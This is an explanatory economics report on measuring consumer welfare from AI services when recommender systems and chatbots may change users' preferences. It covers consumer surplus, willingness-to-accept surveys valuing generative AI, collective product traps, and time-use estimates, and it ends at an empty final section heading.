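# Measuring consumer welfare from AI when the systems also shape what people prefer

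## What a measure of consumer welfare assumes about preferences

Consumer welfare is the benefit that people get from the goods and services they use. Economists usually express it in money, because payments show how much of one thing a person will give up for another. Many AI services cost their users little or nothing, so revenue is a poor guide to their worth, and economists have to estimate the benefit in other ways. A recommender system, software that picks which songs, videos or posts a person sees next, supplies what its users want but may also change their preferences over time. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the product, policy or system being evaluated, and the standard measures of consumer welfare assume no such dependence.

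A subscriber to a music service might play far more jazz after a year of its recommendations than she did before. Whether she is better off depends on why she plays it, and her listening record does not show the reason.

### Consumer surplus

The basic measure is consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its user in money minus what the user pays for it. Alfred Marshall explained it in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, with the example of a man who buys tea. At 20 shillings a pound, the man would buy one pound a year. He would buy a second if the price fell to 14 shillings, and one more at each of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 shillings. The actual price is 2 shillings, so he buys seven pounds and pays 14 shillings. The seven pounds are worth at least 20 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 59 shillings to him, which leaves a surplus of at least 45 shillings.

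A demand curve plots the prices consumers are willing to pay against quantity, and consumer surplus is the area under the curve and above the price. When a service is free, the whole area under the curve is surplus.

Marshall qualified the calculation in three ways. It holds other things equal, so nobody can separately value two goods that serve the same purpose and then add the results. A pound's worth of satisfaction also means more to a poor person than to a rich one. And the list of prices people would pay is "highly conjectural except in the neighbourhood of the customary price", since nobody observes how much tea people would buy at ten times its usual price. Marshall thought this last problem unimportant in practice, because most applications concern small price changes. It matters a good deal for an AI service, where the usual question is what people would lose if the service vanished.

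### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

When something has no market price, researchers can ask people how much they value it in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something they lack. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would accept to give up something they have. In an experiment described in the World Happiness Report (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked one group of Facebook users the most they would pay per month to use it, and another group the least they would accept per month to stop using it.

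Under textbook theory, the most people would pay for a good (willingness to pay, or WTP) should differ negligibly from the least they would accept to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA), as Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler noted in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990). In many experiments, however, WTA is about twice WTP, and for free digital services the gap can be much larger. In *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?* (2018), Sunstein reported a pilot with a median WTP of $1 a month and a median WTA of $59. He suspected that many people gave a low WTP to protest the question.

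The working paper *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* lists the usual explanations for why people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. One is an income effect: a person's budget limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Another is a lack of substitutes, since a modest sum cannot make up for losing something irreplaceable. The other two, both psychological, are the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it, and loss aversion, in which a loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain. An owner may also hold out for a high price to avoid selling below the going rate, even if owning the thing has not changed how much she values it.

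WTA is also hard to predict from WTP. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 US adults with real money at stake and found that the two valuations of a lottery were at best slightly correlated. Choosing to measure WTP or WTA can therefore change whether a policy is judged worthwhile. A standard test in benefit–cost analysis asks whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers, and whether the losers could pay the winners to forgo it. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, pointed out that the two parts of this test are more likely to conflict when WTA and WTP are far apart.

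If the endowment effect explains part of the gap, then having a service changes how much a person values it. This is a small case of endogenous preferences, and it occurs even without recommendations from an algorithm.

### From a choice to a claim about welfare

Measures based on demand curves and on survey answers both rely on revealed preference, the method of inferring what a person prefers from what they choose. In 2016, the economist Douglas Bernheim set out the premises that connect these choices to welfare: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgments, and people choose so as to benefit themselves. These premises are appealing because they replace a hard question with an easy one. To learn whether a woman is better off with a salad or a sandwich, an economist only needs to find out which she would choose.

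The argument about the jazz listener relies on three assumptions, each of which can be wrong. The first is that her choosing jazz shows that she prefers it. The second is that her preference is stable, so it can be used to judge her situation both with and without the service. The third is that satisfying this preference makes her better off.

A choice may not reflect a preference. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguished revealed preferences, which fit a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They named five conditions under which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Their evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default in their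 retirement plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86% to 96% were. The employees' interests probably did not change that much with the default. Similarly, when a listener lets a jazz playlist run on after her own album has ended, her listening may reflect the default more than her interests.

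The assumption that preferences are stable is harder to defend. According to the 2022 article *Debiasing or regularisation?*, welfare economists before the 1980s agreed that preferences were complete, consistent and independent of context. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, described two findings that contradict this view. Adding a third "decoy" product to a shelf can make shoppers more likely to buy one of the original two. People who choose one lottery ticket over another sometimes put a higher price on the ticket they turned down. Bernheim concluded that the premise of stable preferences is untenable, but that welfare economics can do without it. He ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

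Decoys and price tags change a choice immediately, but tastes can also change over time, as Marshall had already seen. His law that each extra unit of a good adds less benefit than the last assumes that there is no time for the person's character or tastes to change. Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, but that over such a period the man "is not the same at the beginning as at the end of ...".

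The last step, from satisfying a preference to being better off, is as much a philosophical question as an economic one. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguished three versions of the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The relevant preferences may be those people actually have, those they can form with accurate information and considered judgment, or those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Fumagalli defended the middle version. A weaker view treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, which is reliable when they seek their own benefit and judge it well. Marshall in effect accepted something like this. He noted that people's desires and the satisfactions they realize might differ considerably, because many desires come from habit and many rest on expectations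 that are never fulfilled. Since he could measure neither directly, he used the price people will pay as a measure of both.

Technology companies rely on the same inference when they use records of clicks, viewing time and return visits, known as engagement metrics, to guide their products. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025) describes how companies assume that the time a user spends on videos is the time she wants to spend, and that what she wants is best for her.

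### Four reasons for playing more jazz

An AI system can change what a person chooses by changing the options or their cost, the person's beliefs, the person's tastes, or the person's habits and self-control. A record of what the person listens to, for example, may look the same in all four cases.

Suppose the service has licensed thousands of jazz recordings, or has made good ones quicker to find. The listener wants what she always wanted and can now get it for less money or time. Consumer surplus suits this case because her demand curve stays the same while the price falls, which enlarges the area between them.

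In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain even Marshall's music lover without a change in tastes. In their model, people value the "appreciation" they get from music rather than the hours they spend listening. They produce appreciation from listening time and a stock of skill, which past listening builds up. As skill grows, an hour yields more appreciation, so the effective cost of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it. If her demand is elastic enough, she also listens for more hours. In a harmful addiction, past use depletes the stock, so a user whose demand is inelastic takes more and more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it, even though his tastes are constant. Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is convenient for measuring welfare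 because fixed tastes always provide a single standard.

A false belief can lead someone to choose badly even when nothing is wrong with her tastes. In Bernheim's example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, her favorite. Similarly, a listener may play more jazz because she has learned that she likes it, which is a gain, or because she has come to overrate it.

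Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, modelled how a provider can produce either result. Their consumer has fixed tastes that she does not know, and she estimates them from how much she enjoyed past bundles of goods, much as a statistician fits a regression. What she learns depends on which goods she consumes together. Suppose she overrates a jazz track by two units of enjoyment and underrates a soul track by two. A playlist with equal numbers of each is then, on average, as pleasant as she expects, so she keeps both errors for as long as the service keeps the mixture. She would correct them fastest by hearing single tracks. In the paper's application to a monopolist, misjudged tastes moved money between buyer and seller through the price. They also led to the wrong bundle, which lowers total welfare or at best leaves it unchanged.

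Changes in belief can at least be corrected for in principle, by valuing the good according to what an informed person would choose. Woodford described an experiment in which Allcott and Taubinsky offered US consumers efficient and older kinds of light bulb, with and without information on energy costs, and treated the informed demand curve as the true one. By that standard, a modest subsidy for efficient bulbs raised welfare and a ban on the older kind lowered it.

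Suppose instead that the listener's beliefs were accurate. She knew what jazz sounded like and how it made her feel, and she did not care for it, but after a year of hearing it, she does. Her tastes have changed in the strict sense that she values the same outcome differently with the facts held constant. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argued that systems which learn preferences from behaviour can cause such changes, because recommendations change what people play, and what they play helps form what they like. More information does not help here. Bernheim would override a judgment only where it rests on a misunderstanding of what an option leads to, and the listener misunderstood nothing before or after her tastes changed. A service full of jazz may be worth little to her by her old tastes, but it is worth a lot by her new ones.

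Finally, she may play more jazz without liking it more or thinking better of it. Late at night, the next track starts by itself and she keeps listening. Beshears and colleagues gave a numerical model of such lapses, in which a person counts everything after the present moment at half weight. Suppose that by switching off she loses 4 units of enjoyment tonight and gains 6 units of rest tomorrow. In the morning, both lie in the future, and switching off looks worthwhile: ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. At midnight, the loss is immediate and counts in full, so the total is negative: ½ × 6 − 4 = −1. She therefore plans to stop but carries on. Her choices reveal two conflicting preferences, and an economist who values the service by her midnight behaviour will count the hours she had planned to spend asleep as a benefit of the service.

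Better data on what people do is not enough to tell these cases apart. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn from behaviour both how rational someone is and what they prefer.

### The measurement problem

An economist who computes a surplus compares two situations, one with the service and one without, by a single standard. Write V(with; old) for the money value of the situation with the service as judged by the listener's old tastes, and so on for the other combinations. If her tastes stay put, there is one difference to compute. If the service changes them, there are two:

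V(with; old) − V(without; old)

V(with; new) − V(without; new)

The measured gain can depend heavily on whether her old or new tastes are used. In an invented example, a month with the service is worth $12 after the fee by her old tastes, and a month with her old record collection is worth $10. By her new tastes, the service is worth $15 and the collection $4. The gain from the service is $2 by her old tastes and $11 by her new ones. Of the $9 difference, $3 comes from her valuing the service more and $6 from her valuing her records less. A system can thus raise its measured value by making users care less for the alternatives.

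Subtracting the old value of the records from the new value of the service, $15 − $10, does not solve this problem. Each figure measures what the consumer would trade under one set of tastes, and a dollar may not represent the same amount of welfare under the other. The analyst has to choose the evaluating preferences, those used as the standard, and the consumer's choices do not determine which they should be.

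Researchers who use surveys tend to measure welfare by people's current preferences without saying that they have chosen to do so. To estimate the surplus from generative AI, for example, they ask current users how much money they would accept to give up a service that has already had time to change their tastes.

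## Putting a money value on access to AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Americans get about $172 billion worth of value a year from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, beyond what they pay for them. The study used an online choice experiment, in which researchers offer people money to go without something and work out its value from who accepts. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) had developed the method for free digital goods. The median Facebook user in that earlier study wanted about $48 to leave the site for a month.

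### From one question to a national total

The March 2026 survey had 1,908 usable responses, and the July 2025 round had 1,491. The respondents came from Prolific, an online panel, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers screened out anyone who had never used generative AI. Each remaining respondent saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would accept it to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning.

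This question measures willingness to accept, which the researchers chose because the respondents already had the tools. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the answer is already net of subscription fees. Someone who gets $50 of value a month from a $20 plan saves $20 by giving it up, so she needs only $30 in compensation, which is her consumer surplus.

One answer reveals little about one person. A woman who turns down $50 might have taken $60 or held out for $5,000. But chance decides who sees which offer, so the people who saw $50 should resemble those who saw $500, and the shares refusing at each price trace out a demand curve. The researchers smoothed this curve with a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, in which p is the offer in dollars:

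ln(share accepting / share refusing) = a + b × ln p

The slope b measures how strongly people respond to money. At the median WTA, m, half accept and half refuse, so the left side is zero and m = exp(−a/b). Writing the model with m in place of a gives:

share refusing = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)

The mean WTA is the area under this curve of refusals. Suppose three users would accept no less than $10, $30 and $800. All three refuse $9, two refuse $29, and one refuses $799, so adding up the refusals dollar by dollar gives the sum of their valuations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stopped adding at $500, their highest offer. The third user therefore counts as $500, and the mean is (10 + 30 + 500) / 3 = $180, while the median is $30.

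In the surveys, the capped mean rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median from $3.39 to $11.48. To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by twelve months and by the number of users. A separate survey found that 48% of adults were users in the first round and 56% in the second. The researchers applied those shares to the population aged 18 to 64, which gave 98.8 million users and then 115.3 million. The national total rose from $116 billion a year to $172 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations among the original number of users, $20 billion from additional users at the original valuation, and $5 billion from the rise in valuation applied to the additional users.

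By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth came from having more users.

Frequency of use is the strongest predictor of how much people value the tools. With other characteristics held constant, the median valuation is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. It is about $9 higher for people who use AI at work, and only about $3 higher for those with a paid subscription. These associations do not show whether people use AI often because they value it, or whether frequent use leads them to value it more.

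Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve is also a guess at how much people would demand to go without AI for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought people might demand more than twelve times as much, which is plausible for anyone who could put a task off for a month but not for a year. But people would have longer to find substitutes or relearn old methods, which would lower the figure.

### How much depends on the $500 cap

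The mean is more than ten times the median, and most of the gap comes from people who turn down large offers. The paper does not report the slope b, but its median and mean are enough to work it out. The calculations in this subsection are original to this report.

If b were 1, the mean up to the $500 cap would be m × ln(1 + 500/m). With m = 11.48, that is 11.48 × ln(44.55), or about $44. The published mean of $124.50 is nearly three times as large, so refusals must fall more slowly as the offer rises, and b must be well below 1. A b of about 0.41 reproduces the published mean. On that curve, 35% of users refuse $50, and about half as many, 18%, refuse $500.

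When b is 1 or less, the area under the curve has no limit. For large offers, the share refusing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/p^b, which is too slow for the sum to settle down. The mean then grows for as long as the cap does:

| Cap on monthly compensation | Mean WTA | Annual total for 115.3 million users |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $76 | $105 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

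The last row is probably too high. In the survey, 12% refused $500, but the fitted curve implies 18%. Even if all of that 12% also refused every offer up to $1,000, doubling the cap would add $60 (12% of $500) to the mean, bringing the total to about $255 billion. With seven offers and 1,908 respondents, only about 270 people saw the $500 offer, so the top of the curve depends on roughly 33 refusals.

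Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the cap conservative because counting valuations above $500 would raise the estimate. They are right, but the size of the total depends largely on the choice of $500. That choice does not affect the median. If every user valued AI at the median of $11.48 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year. The median cannot replace the mean, because a national surplus has to include people with very high valuations, but it better describes a typical user.

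The contrast was even greater in the first estimates. In a December 2024 survey of 502 people, the median value was 52 cents a month, but Collis and Brynjolfsson put consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. Their estimate appeared in a newspaper article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

### Answers with nothing at stake

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when a choice has no consequences. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. A respondent may turn down $500 to express how much she likes AI, or because she dislikes the idea of a researcher paying her to stop. If 5% of respondents would refuse any offer on principle, they could add up to $25 (5% of $500) to the capped monthly mean, or about $35 billion a year in total.

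Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged the problem and argued that, because the bias is probably present in every round, changes over time are more informative than levels. This argument is reasonable if the bias stays about the same size, but weaker if public feeling about AI changes between rounds, since principled refusals could then become more or less common.

Researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by carrying out some of participants' choices. Participants in the 2019 experiments received money only if they went without the good. *How much is social media worth?* used second-price auctions in which Facebook users bid the payment they would need to stop using it. In the simplest version for sellers, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose a user needs $40 and the next-lowest bid is $50. She wins and receives $50 if she bids $40, but gets nothing if she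 bids $60. Exaggerating can make her lose the auction but can never raise her payment, so her best bid is the amount she needs.

The same test would be hard to run for AI. Researchers can check whether a Facebook account is active, but a person can reach a chatbot through many sites, and companies now build generative AI into search engines and customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that respondents may overlook these embedded uses when they name a value, which would make the estimate too low.

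### Why so few people pay

Card payments are choices made with real money, and they look much less impressive than the survey results. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses credit and debit card records for 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, about 2.9% of them paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which makes Grok. Nearly all of those who paid had plans costing $30 a month or less. The study excluded free use and subscriptions bought by businesses.

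Both findings can be true because they concern different choices. Someone deciding whether to subscribe compares the paid plan with the free one, while the survey respondent compares having all AI tools with having none. Suppose a man would need $60 a month to give up free chatbots and values a $20 paid plan at $70. The upgrade is worth only $10 to him, less than its $20 price, so he does not subscribe, and the card data don't include his $60 surplus.

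Competition widens the gap between what people would pay for one chatbot and what they would lose without any, because many ChatGPT users could easily switch to Gemini if ChatGPT began to charge everyone. Egan and colleagues estimated a model of demand in which consumers have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall, and see the services as increasingly close substitutes. They concluded that consumers will probably keep a large share of the surplus unless one company's models become much better than the others. Marshall's warning about goods that serve the same purpose applies here, since the separate values of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not add up to the value of having at least one of them.

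Between 20% and 45% of subscribers to the four providers were still paying a year later. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, gives a median of 91% for business software but notes that the two are not directly comparable. Subscribers who cancel may have switched to a rival or gone back to a free version, and switching rises around major model releases. High turnover is therefore evidence of weak attachment to a provider, but it doesn't show how attached people are to AI.

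The card data give one reason to doubt the survey average. About a quarter of the survey's respondents had a paid subscription, but if 56% of adults use generative AI and 2.9% of consumers pay, only about 5% of users pay. Part of the gap arises because the survey counted plans paid for by employers and tools from other companies. But Prolific's members may also be heavier users than most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the number of users from an outside source, which corrects for a panel that contains too many users but not for one whose users are unusually heavy. Since frequent users have much higher valuations, such a panel would raise the mean.

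Payment is somewhat more common in Britain, where about one in twenty adults pays for AI tools and consumers spend more than £1 billion a year on them, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026). About 16% of people in office-based roles such as academic and IT work subscribe, compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives. This fits the survey's finding that people who use AI at work value it more. Much of that value presumably comes from saving time.

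### Comparing the surplus with revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, a ratio of about twelve to one. The $14.2 billion figure is out of date because it comes from a forecast of spending on generative AI models that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025.

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Most of the growth since the Gartner forecast may have come from businesses, so the total is the wrong figure to compare with a consumer surplus. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and about 20% of Anthropic's at the beginning of 2026. If those shares still held in July, the two companies' consumer revenue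 was between $20 billion and $60 billion a year, depending on how the $100 billion was split between them.

The July surplus of $183 billion is three to nine times the consumer revenue. The surplus covers only the United States while the revenue is worldwide, so a purely American comparison would give a higher ratio. Including consumer sales by Google and other companies would lower it. The remaining $40 billion to $80 billion of revenue came from businesses and other customers outside the consumer market. Excluding this money is right in principle, but the survey doesn't clearly separate consumer use from business use. Nearly half the respondents used AI for their jobs, and the question covered every tool they had, including any their employer paid for.

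### GDP-B

Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods at their market prices, so a free chatbot adds nothing to measured consumption, however useful it is. GDP can even move in the wrong direction. When people replace paid text messages with WhatsApp, GDP records the drop in spending but not the benefit to users. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes an extended measure that counts such benefits (the "B" stands for "benefits"). National statistical offices could publish it alongside GDP, which it is not meant to replace.

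A new good has no price in the period before it exists, so economists use a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. They then treat the good's arrival as a fall from the reservation price to the actual one, which raises people's real consumption. For a free good, the actual price is zero, and economists use choice experiments to estimate the value that a market would otherwise reveal. By this method, Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US welfare growth from 2004 to 2017, and improvements in smartphones added about 0.63.

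One objection is that advertising pays for free services and GDP already counts advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, regardless of how much those people value the content around it, so a page that a few readers love earns less than a dull page with many readers. Another objection is that users give up time, attention and data to use free services. The reply is that a person who says how much money she would need to leave Facebook has already subtracted these losses, as far as she cares about them.

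That second reply depends on the preferences people have when researchers question them. If a service leads its users to care less about privacy, they subtract less for losing it, and GDP-B rises. GDP-B would also rise if people demanded more money to give up chatbots only because they had grown dependent on them or lost the skills they used before. The 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise among the effects it left out. The concern has some empirical support, since people who spend time away from Facebook then ask for less money to stay away.

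### Leaving alone and leaving together

The survey question can also mislead when tastes never change, because it asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. If a product's users affect one another, this can make a harmful product look valuable.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, showed this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while other people kept theirs. A computer then drew a random offer, and participants whose stated minimum was below it could be paid that amount and required to deactivate. As in the auctions, participants did best by stating their true minimum. Users demanded an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram, so by the usual standard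 both platforms were a clear benefit.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own, which they said they would do if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something. Including non-users raised the averages to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

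The two questions compare using the platform with different alternatives. Write u(use, others) for the value of using it while others do, and so on:

individual surplus = u(use, others) − price − u(abstain, others)

market surplus = u(use, others) − price − u(abstain, nobody)

Bursztyn and colleagues set the last term, the value of life without the platform, to zero. The two surpluses then differ only by the value of abstaining while others use the platform. Over four weeks, this value is −24 − 55 = −$79 for the average TikTok user and −6 − 47 = −$53 for the average Instagram user. Being the only one left out is so unpleasant that people would rather stay on a platform they wish did not exist, which the researchers call a product market trap. When asked why they stayed, users who wished the platform did not exist most often cited fear of missing out.

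They also tested whether the students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of getting other people off their phones, by repeating the experiment with navigation and maps apps, where a non-user loses little when others use the product. Users valued maps less in the collective question than in the individual one, but the average value remained clearly positive. The sample is a greater weakness, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually ready to quit.

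The sum a student demands to quit a platform while others stay also depends on the alternatives, which change when everyone quits. Bursztyn and Gentzkow, with co-authors, found that people valued other social apps substantially more under a TikTok ban than when only they had to leave TikTok. Under a ban, friends and content move to the other apps. But getting everyone to leave is difficult. A May 2026 research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute reported that only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with the country's social media ban, while young teenagers would consider compliance worthwhile only if about two-thirds complied.

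A company can profit from a trap by making life worse for people who do not use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and messages from other iPhones in blue. The green bubbles do not improve the iPhone, but they can embarrass people who lack one. Users may then demand more money to give up their iPhones, and a study that measured only individual valuations would count the increase as a gain in consumer surplus.

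Chatbots are less social than TikTok, but people still compete with others who use them. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, asked parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. The parents answered for several scenarios, and a random draw could turn their answer into a real purchase. They were willing to pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI than when 20% did.

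The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on quantitative skills, but their willingness to pay hardly changed. They were more likely to support restrictions, with 57% preferring that no student use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not received the warning. A stronger warning in a later experiment reduced demand, though parents still offered more when more of their children's peers used AI.

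The parents' demand rose because a child without AI would fall further behind, not because they took other families' use of it as a sign of quality. In a separate experiment, information about how many teenagers used AI changed neither the parents' opinion of its quality nor the importance they attached to critical thinking. A parent's willingness to pay therefore includes the value of keeping a child from falling further behind. Similarly, if an office worker would need $200 to give up chatbots for a month while her colleagues kept theirs, part of that could be for the help she would lose and part for the advantage her colleagues would gain over her.

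## Valuing the time that AI saves

People often use AI to finish a task sooner, so economists can also value AI by counting the minutes it saves and putting a price on them. The right price depends on what people do with the time. An hour of paid work has an obvious value, while an hour spent on a social media feed may be worth much less.

### The price of an hour

The standard way to price time comes from Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, which treats a household as a small factory that combines goods and time to produce the things it wants. Seeing a play, for example, takes a ticket and an evening. Its full price includes the earnings that the playgoer gives up:

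full price = cost of goods + hours needed × hourly wage

At a wage of $20 an hour, a three-hour play with a $40 ticket costs $100.

Someone who can choose her hours will divide them between work, chores and leisure until the last hour of each is worth the same to her. Suppose she earns $20 an hour and values her last hour of leisure at $15. She gains $5 by working that hour instead. As she works more, her remaining leisure becomes more valuable, and she stops when its last hour is also worth $20. If a chatbot then saves her an hour of chores, that hour is worth about $20 whether she works or rests, so economists value saved time at or near the wage.

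Valuing saved time at the wage works only for small savings, since the twentieth free hour in a week is worth less than the first. The wage should also be net of tax, and it is a poor guide for people who cannot choose their hours. Becker noted that time is often worth less in the evenings and at weekends, when many firms are closed. His example was an ocean liner that always included a weekend in its crossing to save businessmen's time. People who use AI at home probably do so mostly in the evenings and at weekends.

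Official statistics can miss these time savings entirely. In Becker's example, the measured productivity of American barbers had grown little since 1929, although safety and electric razors had saved men the trip to the shop, the wait and some of the shaving time. The statistics also miss the evening that someone saves by having a chatbot compare dishwashers.

### From hours online to a surplus

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow estimated the value of the internet from the value of the time people spent on it in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). Americans spent about 0.2% of their consumer budgets on internet access but around 10% of their leisure time online, so what they gave up to use it was mainly time. An hour online costs someone who earns $40 an hour twice as much in forgone wages as someone who earns $20. High earners spent less of their leisure time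 online, and Goolsbee and Klenow used the size of that difference to estimate how demand responds to this cost.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a straight-line demand curve, for which:

surplus = (hours × wage) / (2 × elasticity)

The elasticity is the percentage fall in hours when time becomes 1% more expensive. In an invented example, a man who earns $20 an hour spends seven hours a week online, which costs him $140 of time. If the elasticity is 1.5, his surplus is 140 / (2 × 1.5), or about $47 a week. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the surplus at about 2% of full income (what people would earn if they worked all their hours, plus any other income), or several thousand dollars per user.

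Like engagement metrics, this method treats time spent as evidence of value, so the estimated surplus doubles if autoplay keeps people on a feed twice as long. It also undervalues a chatbot that takes two minutes to answer a question that used to take thirty, because it treats the shorter time as a sign of lower value. To value such a tool, researchers have to look at how it changes the rest of a person's day.

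### What households did after adopting ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) came closest to this, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The households had let the research company Comscore log which sites they visited and for how long. The researchers used a language model to label 160,000 sites by purpose. Google and Amazon counted as productive, Facebook and ESPN as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on these computers.

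Simply comparing ChatGPT users with non-users could mislead. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without either causing the other. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should affect the outcome only through adoption. Their instrument was the share of a household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the flash-card site Quizlet. A site qualified if ChatGPT could do or help with at least four of its five main activities. They compared households of similar age and income in the same region, and adjusted for the general types of site they visited.

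Among 42,886 households, those with more of this exposure in 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew more between 2022 and 2024. For each log unit of exposure, the chance of adoption rose by 0.019 and the log of leisure browsing time rose by 0.029. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of adoption, about 1.5 in logs, so leisure browsing grew to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Total browsing grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level, while productive browsing, including time on ChatGPT, rose by only 1%.

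Two other results suggest that ChatGPT caused the change. More exposed and less exposed households followed similar paths in the year before its release, and the gap in leisure browsing opened mainly in 2024, when adoption surged. People also seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for chores and study. In the half-hour windows when they used it, about 80% of their browsing time went to productive sites and 8% to leisure sites.

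The size of the effect is much less certain. The published statistics imply a 95% range for leisure browsing from 1.1 to about 18 times its earlier level. For productive browsing, the range is from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a tripling, so the study does not rule out a large change in either direction. The central estimates are also hard to reconcile. Productive and mixed sites took up about 81% of browsing time in 2021. If that time had stayed the same and all other browsing had grown 4.5-fold, the total would have risen by about two-thirds, far short of the estimated 3.5-fold rise. Part of the reason may be that the researchers averaged proportional changes, so a household that went from two minutes of leisure browsing to nine minutes counts as much as one that went from two hours to nine hours.

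The result also depends on the instrument. In a comparison without it, productive browsing rose by 71% more among adopters than among other households, and leisure browsing by 48% more. The instrument could fail if browsing habits in 2021 affected leisure in 2024 other than through ChatGPT adoption. For example, a student who used Quizlet heavily in 2021 may have left school by 2024 and have more time for games. The study also counts households that used ChatGPT only on their phones as non-adopters. If exposure led many households to use it that way, the study understates adoption and overstates the effect per adopter.

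Even if the estimates are right, the extra leisure minutes must have come from something the data do not cover, such as phones, television, offline chores, paid work or sleep, because productive browsing on the home computer stayed flat. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, Schubert attributed the rise in total browsing to time online becoming more attractive overall. But a household that only moved its scrolling from a phone to a laptop gained no leisure, and one that slept less to browse more may be worse off.

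### From browsing time to efficiency

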